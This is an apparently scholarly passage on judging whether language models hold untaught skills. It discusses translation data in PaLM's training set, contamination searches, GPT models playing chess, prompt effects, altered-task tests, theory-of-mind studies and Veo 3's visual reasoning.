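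Briakou and colleagues found more than 30 million pairs linking English to 44 other languages, including 43,046 for Bengali. Some of these will be false matches, since both programs make mistakes, probably more of them in languages with less data. But even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were false, over 4,000 would be real. The researchers checked the quality of the French pairs by training an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how far a translation shares its word sequences with a human one. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection scored 38.1.

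The audit also found the labels people put before translations, such as "French:" or "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues prompted the full PaLM with a language's own name for itself instead of its English name, zero-shot translation out of English improved considerably. For Bengali, the share of outputs in Bengali rose from 66.5% to 99.5%, so some of what had looked like poor translation was output in the wrong language.

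Finding translations in the data refutes the claim that PaLM had none to learn from, but it does not show that PaLM needed them. To test that, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with one billion and eight billion weights. They sorted PaLM's text into English, other single languages, bilingual text without translations, and text with translations, which made up only 0.5% of the training examples. They then removed one kind after another and filled the gap with more of the rest, so that every model trained on the same amount of text. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt:

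| Training data | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score when half a percent of its data was removed. The larger model lost less than two points, and it could still translate to some extent after training on English alone. Briakou and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their filters were imperfect, so the "English" text still contained some foreign text, and a larger model may make better use of it. The larger model may also use spellings that related languages share, which would fit the finding that the English-only model could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet.

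For Bengali, the experiment gives little evidence on whether PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, would follow the trend and hardly need translations. Bengali belongs to a group of 29 languages with little data. On these, the eight-billion-weight model scored only 2.6 even with the full mixture, so removing the translations could hardly lower its score. Training a model of PaLM's size without the Bengali pairs would settle the matter, but nobody has published that experiment.

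### Foreign text in English data

OpenAI had met the same difficulty with GPT-2, whose filtered data still contained ten megabytes of French. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues report that the model's translations surprised them, so they ran a language detector on the data and found the French. The French made up 0.025% of the 40 gigabytes of text they had collected from web pages that Reddit users linked to, almost exactly Bengali's share of PaLM's much larger data. Earlier researchers who trained translation systems without translated examples had typically used about 500 times as much French.

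GPT-2 translated poorly between English and French. When prompted with example sentence pairs and then a new sentence, it scored 5 BLEU into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. Its command of English helped it score 11.5 into English, but the best system trained without translations scored 33.5.

Radford and colleagues also print six passages from the training data in which a writer quotes some French and translates it into English, or the reverse. One person complains that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". A filter that removes non-English pages will keep passages like this because the pages around them are in English. They demonstrate translation, though they are unlikely to contain the test sentences. GPT-2 was therefore exposed to the task, but it probably still had to work out most of its translations itself, and it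 did so badly.

Such leaks are common. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six collections of supposedly English text and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million foreign tokens. Foreign text made up 0.78% of the data for Facebook's RoBERTa and 0.22% of the data for Google's T5, even though T5's data had already been filtered by language. The classifier also mislabeled some English as foreign. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the "foreign" lines from a collection of stories, 55 were English.

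Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested models on labelling parts of speech in about fifty languages. RoBERTa did better in languages with more text in its training data, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger. A language's similarity to English mattered less. For T5 the correlation was only 0.13, which they attributed partly to a vocabulary that could not represent many non-Latin characters. RoBERTa's results suggest that exposure to a language helped, but languages that are common on the web may be easier for other reasons. Blevins and Zettlemoyer pointed out that retraining the models on text known to be purely English would settle whether exposure was responsible, but they thought this nearly impossible at that scale.

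### Removing the examples

Researchers who train their own models on public data can come closer to that experiment. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained from scratch with and without bilingual documents. Removing those documents lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Most of the bilingual text (72%) was code-switching, in which a writer moves between languages without translating. Adding back only the code-switching text raised the score to 12.4. Adding back only the documents with translations, which made up between 10% and 17% of the bilingual text, raised it to 20.2.

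So most of the model's translation ability came from translations in the training data, and little came from text that merely mixed languages. Part of the drop again came from writing in the wrong language. When asked to translate English into German, the model without bilingual data wrote German 43.6% of the time, against 86.6% for the full model. But the models that lacked translations were also worse when they did write German, scoring 18.5 against 25.1. The remaining 9.8 BLEU could come from patterns that languages share or from translations that the filter missed. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) trained a model on nine languages and deliberately added no translated text, but small amounts got in anyway.

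*Just Go Parallel* (2025) ties the effect to particular words. The researchers searched a public, mostly English dataset for words that appear near their translations, and found that models translated these words correctly more often than others. They also trained a model on translations first and on other text afterwards. The model completely lost its ability to translate once the translations ran out. An audit of its training data would therefore find many translations, even though the finished model could not translate, at least with the prompts the researchers tried.

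### Stored answers or procedures

Translation pairs are examples of the task, and a model might store their answers or learn from them how to produce new ones. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these possibilities for simple mathematics. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and looked for the training documents that had made the models' answers more likely.

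The exact way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the answer changes, which is hopeless for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation from statistics instead:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L(x, θ) is the loss on the document, and f(θ) is the log-probability of the model's answer. The last factor, the gradient of the loss, is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss on x fastest. The matrix H describes how the overall training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying the gradient by −H⁻¹ estimates how the weights would move if the document counted slightly more in training, and ∇f(θ) converts that movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. H is too large to compute for such models, so they approximated it as well. As a check, they removed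 the top-ranked documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and trained again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

The researchers ranked five million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by influence for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. A factual question might ask for the tallest mountain, and a mathematical one for (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of the line between two points. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. For the smaller model, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. They counted generously, treating two documents that each gave one step of a calculation as an answer.

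Text on how to find a slope, as a formula or as computer code, did rank highly for the slope questions. Such documents were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas a document that helped with one factual question rarely helped with another. We would expect this if the models had learned a method. Questions that looked similar but required no calculation mostly did not show this pattern.

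The sample is the main weakness, because the decisive documents might be among the training data that Ruis and colleagues did not rank. They think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, and have some evidence, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found answers to individual steps in the sample, but outside the top 500. However, a memorised fact could have no single influential source. If thousands of pages contain "7 − 4 = 3", removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The arithmetic results are therefore compatible with a model that has memorised small sums and learned a procedure for combining them, though the slope results are harder to explain this way.

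If Ruis and colleagues are right, these models learned the method from training text in which people had written it out many times, rather than reciting answers. It would therefore be misleading to say that nobody taught them.

### How much a failed search proves

When an auditor searches the training data for examples of a skill and finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Suppose the search has a probability s of finding an example if the data contain any. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the data contain one by 1 − s. If the odds were even before the search, the chance that the data contain examples falls to one in three when s = 0.5 and to about one in a hundred when s = 0.99.

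We seldom know s, the chance that a search finds at least one example of the skill if the data contain any. Even when there are many examples, s can be low, because a search's misses usually aren't independent. If they were, a search that catches each example one time in ten would miss all of fifty examples only about once in 200 searches. But OpenAI's search for three-digit sums in GPT-3's data, for instance, would have missed every sum set out in columns, however many there were.

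Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's test questions for runs of eight words that also occurred in the training data. On common language-modelling tests, 1% to 6% of the runs did. The effect on scores was small. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9% when they left out every overlapping question. But a search for shared words can't find reworded questions.

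The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search of that data for reworded test questions. These were widespread, although the Olmo team had made strong efforts to filter out duplicates. When the researchers fine-tuned models on reworded questions, accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a comparison test in the same area stayed flat.

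The models also improved on questions from the same test that they had not trained on, so recall of particular answers can't fully explain the gains. They seem to have learned something about that kind of question that did not carry over to similar ones. On programming problems, however, training on versions of one test also improved scores on another. A model trained on contaminated data may therefore get an inflated score without learning much, or it may learn a skill that is useful elsewhere. An evaluator needs a second test of the same ability to tell which has happened, and the researchers recommend reporting one.

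Researchers can avoid having to search training data for examples of a skill by using only text written before any examples existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, decades before modern programming languages. They tested models of this type on short Python programming problems. Each prompt included other Python functions as examples, and the models had 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few, and every correct program was either a single line or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

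This is much better evidence that the model learned from the prompt than a failed search would be, even if the skill is slight. It still doesn't guarantee that the training data contained no Python. The model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany because documents with wrong dates or modern introductions can slip past the filter. A page of Python could have slipped past too, though the results can be explained without it.

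### Closed training data

Mitchell could answer CBS because Google had published a breakdown of PaLM's data by language. Nobody outside the company could have checked Pichai's remark about parallel sentences, and a year passed before researchers with access to the data published a count that contradicted it. Outsiders know that OpenAI's training data included chess games because OpenAI mentioned it. Cohere's data are also private, so other researchers can't rank the documents that Ruis and colleagues left out.

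Access to a model's weights is not enough to establish what it was trained on. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) trained its own models on about 200 billion tokens each, because it was unclear what the available open-weight models had already learned from translations. *Critical Confabulation* (2025), a study of how models fill gaps in historical records, used the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 because the researchers could search its entire training set for every sentence of their texts. They knew of no reliable way to detect a closed model's training data from its behaviour.

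*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's behaviour can reveal about its training data. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training but replaced some of the text with their own documents, so any difference between the new model and the original came from those documents. Training on a document once raised the probability the model assigned to it on average, but the researchers could rarely tell whether the model had been trained on that particular document. Training on a whole collection was far easier to detect. Thirteen pairs of documents were enough to detect it 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. But that test requires a closely related model for comparison and similar documents that the model is known not to have been trained on, and an outsider studying a closed model is unlikely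 to have either.

Even that test is narrower than the question about Bengali. It detects whether a model trained on particular documents, but examples of a skill may be scattered across millions of pages that nobody has listed. Complete audits are possible for models such as the one in *OPEN-1B* (2026), whose makers documented the whole training run. That model trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the smallest OLMo 2, and scored below it on most of the reported tests. Surprising skills tend to appear in far larger models, whose training data are usually not public.

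When outsiders can't inspect a model's training data, they can at least test the model on questions whose answers nobody knew when the developer collected the data, such as where an undiscovered software flaw lies. The model can't have memorized those answers, though its training data may still have contained thousands of worked examples of how to find similar ones.

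## What success and failure under prompting show

Outsiders can seldom examine a closed model's training data, so they test the model by prompting it. In the summer of 2023, such tests seemed to show that OpenAI's chat models could not play chess. The models lost track of the board and tried illegal moves. GPT-4, the newest of them, lost to a beginner-level chess computer from the 1990s, according to *Debunking the Chessboard* by the software researcher Mathieu Acher. The programmer Grant Slatton (2023) tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4 and gave it long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason before each move. It lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, and he announced that GPT-4 "cannot play chess".

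### A model that could play chess

On 18 September 2023 Slatton changed his mind. OpenAI had just released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had some training in following instructions but continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton gave it the beginning of a game in PGN, the standard notation for recording chess. A PGN record has a header with the players' names and ratings, followed by the moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The model's move is its prediction of what comes next in the record. With this prompt it beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level Slatton estimated at 1700 Elo, lost respectably at the next level, and never produced an illegal move.

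Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, then

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91% of the points.

Acher spent $100 on a larger test, in which four OpenAI models played Stockfish at various strengths. These are his results, with an illegal move counting as a lost game:

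| Model | How it takes input | Games | Games with an illegal move | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | text to continue | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | too weak to rate |
| text-davinci-003 | text to continue | 52 | 98% | not rated |

Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's overall chess rating at 1750 Elo, give or take 50, which is a good amateur standard. By the Elo formula, GPT-4 would score only about one point in every ten games against it.

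The 16% figure understates how reliably the model played. It made more than 23,000 moves against Stockfish, and 0.3% of them were illegal. In 53 of the 70 games, the illegal "move" was "1-0", the notation for a win by White, or the start of it, nearly always when the model was playing Black. One could call this resigning, since White was clearly winning in 44 of the 48 such positions that Acher had Stockfish analyse. Only eight of the illegal moves broke the rules for how pieces move, and three of those involved a pinned piece, which can't move because that would expose its own king.

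Acher started 73 games with ten random moves to avoid games the model might have memorised. The resulting positions were bizarre and almost certainly new, but the model made an illegal move in only two of the games, so it was not just reproducing whole games from memory. Acher couldn't use these games to rate the model's strength, because random moves usually leave one side winning.

### Why the other models did worse

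In November 2024 a pseudonymous blogger called Dynomight had 13 language models play chess against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes the results as largely expected, except for the surprising result from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A forum summary, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, lists Dynomight's four possible explanations: large base models can all play but instruction training destroys the skill, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess, its architecture suits the game, or different kinds of training data compete with one another.

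A week later Dynomight had a better idea of the cause. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises the new experiments, which used GPT-4o, a later chat model. The two prompt changes that helped most were including three examples of a list of moves with a suitable reply, and having the model write out all the moves so far before adding its own. With both, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

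Three examples are too few to teach chess, so most of the skill must already have been in GPT-4o's weights. Writing out the moves probably helps because it turns a conversation back into something like a PGN record, which the model only has to continue. Instruction training had not destroyed the skill, at least in this model. But a suitable format isn't enough on its own, since text-davinci-003 also continues text and could hardly finish a game.

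Training data may explain why some language models play chess well and others don't. In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN format, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by late 2024. The disclosure does not cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but Adam Karvonen, who trains small language models on chess, guessed from how well it played that its training data included a similar collection.

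So chess was an untaught skill only in the sense that the training objective was not specific to chess. The data contained many games, and someone at OpenAI had selected them by the players' ratings. Boris Power, an OpenAI employee, had said publicly that GPT-4 played at around 1800 Elo. Slatton said he believed this only after seeing the new model play. Most of the people surprised in September 2023 were outside the company, and their prompts had failed to bring out a skill that some employees already knew about.

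### Predicting a weak player

Carlini (2023) points out in *Playing chess with large language models* that such a model predicts how a game record will continue rather than playing to win. Its predictions are usually good moves because most games that people put online are good ones. He tested this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. A strong player would punish it. The model brought out its own king as well, which is one of the worst replies but is what people tend to do when both sides are joking.

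More generally, if the games in the data come from players of different strengths, the best prediction is an average over the kinds of player who might be at the board:

p(move | game so far) = sum over player types of p(type | game so far) × p(move | position, type)

Suppose strong players find the best move in a position 80% of the time and weak players 20%, and that the header of the record makes it 90% likely that the players are strong. A good predictor then gives the best move a probability of 0.74. Now suppose the record contains a blunder that weak players make 20 times as often as strong ones. The chance that the players are strong falls to 31%, and the probability of the best move falls to 0.39. A second such blunder lowers it to 0.21. The position may be no harder than before, and the predictor is still as capable of finding the best move. Its predictions would be less accurate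 if it kept forecasting excellent moves.

Carlini found an effect of this kind. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so he used a program to construct absurd but legal histories for positions from real games. With these histories, the model was only about half as good at finding the right move. Apart from details such as whether a player may still castle, the history doesn't affect which move is best, so an ordinary chess engine would have done equally well with either history. Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred that the players were weak and predicted weak moves, or that the strange moves may have caused it to track the pieces incorrectly. His experiment can't separate these explanations, but on either one, an evaluator who tested the model only on absurd histories would have underestimated its skill on the same positions.

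Slatton similarly noticed that after the model blundered against Stockfish, it could often predict the reply that exploited the blunder. This doesn't prove that the model could have avoided the mistake, because a refutation is easier to spot after the mistake than before it. Still, a program that used the model to predict Stockfish's likely reply before each move might have played better with the same weights. Slatton guessed that a little search of this kind would raise the model's rating above 2000.

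How the program chooses among the model's predictions matters too. When Acher always took the most probable token, the model's rating was 1742. It fell to 1519 when he raised the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the choice, from 0 to 0.8. This is probably because players' mistakes are scattered over many moves, so the most probable move is often a good one even when most players would have chosen a bad one. The famous names in the header hardly mattered, since the rating barely changed when Acher replaced Magnus Carlsen's header with one for an invented tournament between slightly lower-rated players.

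A commenter on Dynomight's first post suspected that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine. These experiments also count against that suspicion, because an engine would not answer one joke opening with another or move a pinned piece.

### Extra steps and extra demands

Someone who replied to Slatton online advised against long prompts and step-by-step reasoning, and recommended staying close to a bare list of moves. The best-known advice for arithmetic is the opposite. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several operations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school problems.

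The sentence contains no mathematics, so it can't have supplied the missing knowledge. It changes how much computation the model does before answering. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer at once, it must do all the operations within that amount. If it writes "5 boxes of 12 is 60" first, the 60 becomes part of its input, and it can use the next tokens for the rest of the problem. This is much like a person who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper but not in their head. We would normally say that such a person can multiply, and specify "on paper" if someone asked.

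The exact wording of a prompt matters more than this explanation suggests. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) lists one model's scores on MultiArith with different prompts. The model scored 57.5% with "Let's think" and 82.0% with a longer sentence, found by a search program, that asked it to work step by step to be sure of the answer. Testing only the first prompt would have underestimated the model's accuracy by more than 20 points, and nobody knows how much a better prompt would add to the second score.

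Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about similar gaps between ability and test performance. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such requirements task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability a test is supposed to measure. In an arithmetic test, putting the numbers in a story adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

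The researchers compared pairs of tests in which one version demanded more of the model than the other. One pair used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat? The answer is $1.50, but many people say $3. In the demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the easier version, the researchers checked only whether it gave "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3". Another pair tested whether a model could predict the last word of a passage. The researchers measured the word's probability either directly or after a prompt asking the model which word was most likely to come next.

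Models did worse on the demanding versions, and the gap was larger for small models and for models with less training. So if a large model passes a written test and a small one fails it, some of the difference may come from how well each handles the format, and they may differ less in the ability being tested than the scores suggest.

But a test with fewer demands can also require less of the skill. A model that rates $1.50 as more likely than $3 when those are the only options may be unable to produce $1.50 without them, and a model that guesses gets half of such questions right. Hu and Frank reply that a less demanding test is not necessarily more lenient, only a purer measure of the skill. That seems right for predicting a word, because the test measures the probability that training shaped. In the coat puzzle, however, working out the answer is most of the skill, and I expect most teachers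 would want to see that work.

Some demands come from how text reaches the model. Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. The paper compares the mistake to a problem with eyesight, which tells us little about whether someone can count.

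### How much a run of failures proves

The essayist Gwern Branwen concluded from early experiments with GPT-3 in 2020 that sampling from a model can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, because a bad answer may always be due to the prompt.

This is correct as a rule about proof, but failures can still be evidence. As with a failed search of the training data, their weight depends on how likely the prompts were to bring out the skill if the model had it. Slatton tried long instructions, board descriptions and reasoning on GPT-4. All three added conversation around the game, when the models needed less of it, so three failures were only slightly stronger evidence than one. A claim that a model lacks a skill is stronger when the prompts differ in kind and at least one resembles the form in which the skill would appear in the training data.

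The other half of Branwen's maxim is less certain. A correct answer proves that the model can produce that answer, but people usually want to conclude more.

### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a pupil who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would wonder whether the pupil had cheated or had memorised questions the tutor reused. Researchers apply the same reasoning to language models. They change a task that a model does well in a way that a memorised answer would not account for, and see whether the model adjusts. This applies the conditional analysis, since the answer should change when the input changes in a way that matters.

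Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this with eleven kinds of task in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, so a model that answers 62 has not adjusted to the new base. A sum with no carry, such as 23 + 34, can't test this because it is 57 in both bases. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped.

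GPT-4 and the other models tested usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse, and often much worse, than on the familiar ones. To check that the models had understood the change, the researchers also asked simpler questions about it, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. Letting the models reason step by step helped but did not close the gap.

Failure in base 9 is evidence that the model's addition procedure is tied to base 10 and that it has no general method that works in any base. The model can still be reliable in base 10, including on sums it was never trained on, and many adults who can add would struggle in base 9 too. The chess result casts more doubt on a claim of skill. Someone who judges whether an opening is legal by tracking the pieces should need little extra effort when two kinds of piece swap places, whereas someone who relies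 on recognising common openings would be unable to judge.

However, altered tasks can add difficulties of their own. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) studies logical reasoning from premises that contradict what models have learned about the world. Models reasoned less accurately from such premises, but recovered part of the lost accuracy when prompted to point out the conflict first. So some of the original failures, like those in chess, occurred because the prompt didn't elicit a skill the models had.

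### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Psychologists test it in children with stories in which someone believes something false. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to language models and suggested that the ability had appeared as a by-product of learning language. In one story a bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, reads the label. A model passes if it predicts that the bag contains popcorn and that Sam believes it contains chocolate. The best models passed most of the time on stories that research assistants had written for the study.

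Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made the bag transparent so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. The model made the same mistake when Sam could not read, and when she had filled the bag herself. New wording had ruled out word-for-word recall, but not a learned pattern in which the person in the story believes whatever the label says. Ullman argued that in such cases a few telling failures should outweigh a high average score.

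Kosinski's later version of the study, from 2024, scored models much more strictly. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character is not misled, and repeated all four with the contents and labels reversed. A model got credit only if it solved all eight. A model that always went by the label would fail, and one that guessed at random between two answers for each story would pass about one task in 256. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

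Ullman's criticism was therefore right about the model he tested, and it improved the test for the next one. GPT-4's result is hard to attribute to a single shortcut, but it doesn't show how the model gets its answers, or whether it would take Sam's beliefs into account in a conversation where nobody has asked about them. Ullman's rule about failures also needs qualifying, because a single failure is informative if it fits a rival explanation that also covers the successes, as the transparent-bag failure does, but may otherwise be a slip.

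### Definitions without applications

Success can also mislead when a test samples the wrong part of a skill. Teachers ask for definitions because a pupil who can define a term can usually also apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, questions whether this holds for models. In one of its examples, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymes, it correctly answers that it doesn't.

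The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, their reported failure rates were 55% for recognising examples of it, 40% for producing examples, and 40% for editing a text so that it became an example.

The 55% is double the actual error rate. Recognising an example is a yes-or-no question, so a model that guesses is wrong half the time, and the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing count as 100%. The models were wrong on a little over a quarter of these questions, which is poor for a model that has just given the definition but much better than guessing.

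It is less clear whether this pattern also differs from how people behave. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to notice it in a story, which is why examiners test both skills. The poem is better evidence of a difference, because few people who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme and hear that a word doesn't rhyme would have chosen that word. The simplest interpretation is that defining a concept and applying it are separate capabilities in these models, so a test of the first is weak evidence for the second.

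### People also fail altered tasks

Grzankowski and colleagues object to inferring from isolated failures that a model lacks an ability, since we don't make that inference about ourselves. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often gave the same answer. In some well-known experiments, people also rate "A and B" as more probable than "A" alone, although it can't be. Psychologists conclude that these people are using a rule of thumb, not that they can't reason about probability. In memory experiments, people who study the words "bed", "rest" and "dream" confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list.

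The best way to compare human and model failures is to look at what happens after the mistake. Most people who answer "two" see the error as soon as someone points it out, and most who stumble in base 9 improve with time and paper. If a model also recovers when the prompt draws attention to the change, its failure looks like a human lapse, but if it repeats the old answer however clearly the prompt describes the change, a memorised pattern is the better explanation. Human failures also differ from a model's in where they occur. A person who can play a sound game of chess for forty moves almost never tries to capture their own pawn, as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct once did.

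Most of these studies tested models from 2023 to 2025, and results for old models don't carry over to new ones. The published alterations are also on the web now, so a current model that answers the transparent-bag question correctly may have been trained on text about it. A fair test therefore requires new alterations.

Some current models still fail even at ordinary chess. *ChessBench* (July 2026), a paper that Anthropic's Claude wrote, reports that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time, and 73% of the time when the prompt listed them. The paper attributes the failures to the model's inability to keep an adequate picture of the board. That may be part of it, but a model given the list only has to copy an entry, and Claude Opus still failed 27% of the time. Something else, perhaps the format of the answer, must also have been going wrong. Since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made legal moves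 99.7% of the time in 2023 when it had a game record to continue, the 8% is better evidence about one way of prompting than about what a 2026 model can do.

### Veo 3 and visual tasks

Prompting can also test video models. Google DeepMind's Veo 3 generates video from a written description and an optional first frame. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at the company gave it a picture and an instruction, then checked whether the resulting video solved a problem. The instruction might be to move a red circle through a maze to the exit, or to outline the objects in a photograph. They tried 62 kinds of task informally and measured performance on seven with more care, generating over 18,000 videos in all. The model had no training aimed at these tasks.

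The model solved 78% of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten videos, compared with 14% for the previous model, Veo 2. The newer model did much worse on visual analogies than on mazes. It could often copy a change of colour or size from one pair of shapes to another, but it did worse than chance when the change was a rotation or a reflection.

Veo 3's failures deserve the same caution as GPT-4's at chess. When the researchers asked it to mark out the separate objects in a picture, it scored 0.74 with a green background and 0.66 with a white one, where 1 is a perfect match. They suspect that the model had seen many green-screen videos. If so, other tasks may also have an untried format that suits the training data. Veo 3 also lost marks in tracing outlines for drawing real edges that the human annotators had left out. Its trouble with rotation is more informative, because a score below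 chance suggests a systematic error, and it would take a different prompt to show whether that error can be overcome.

The successes need checking too. For the informal tasks, the researchers took any success in twelve attempts as a sign that the model had the ability, and a high success rate as a sign that it was reliable. Harding and Sharadin would object that having an ability requires reliability. The model is unlikely to solve a maze by luck, since very few randomly generated videos would show a circle going through the gaps to the exit. But a best-of-ten score doesn't measure how reliable the model is. The model could score 78% by solving 78% of the mazes on every try, or by solving each of those mazes only once in ten tries, in which case a single video would be right about 8% of the time.

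It is also uncertain which system solved the problems. Google's service has a language model rewrite each prompt before Veo 3 receives it, and for a task such as a sudoku the language model may find the answer. To test this, the researchers gave some of the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, which could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot-navigation tasks alone. Veo 3 therefore probably did most of the problem-solving in those cases.

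Google has not published Veo 3's training data, which may well include videos of people solving mazes. The mazes in the test were new, so the model was not replaying a stored solution, but it could have learned what usually happens in such videos. Altering the task, as with Sam's bag, would help show whether the model can find routes. The prompt could ask for the circle to stop at the first dead end, or let it pass through blue walls but not black ones. A model that finds routes should change the circle's path, while one that has learned what maze videos look like would probably carry on to the exit.

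## What studies of internal workings show

A model that finds routes through mazes and one that has only learned what maze videos look like could produce the same video, but they would compute it differently. Researchers who have a model's weights can record those computations. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. At every token, each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs an altered one. The model turns the last layer's vector into a score for every possible next token. The vectors passed between layers are the model's internal activity.

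### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from this activity. To find out whether a chess model keeps track of the pieces, they would run many games through it, save the vectors, label each with the true position and train the probe to predict the label. They would then test it on new games. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the vector x by a table of weights W to get a score for each possible answer, and turns the scores into probabilities:

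p(answer i) = e^(sᵢ) / sum of e^(sⱼ) over all answers j, where s = Wx

A successful probe shows that the vectors carry information about the property, but the model may not use it. Any network passes on traces of its input, and a powerful enough probe could itself work out the position from those traces. Yetman compares this with a street map, which carries information about the ink its printers had in stock, although nobody uses that information to navigate. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions, of which a probe tests only the first: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

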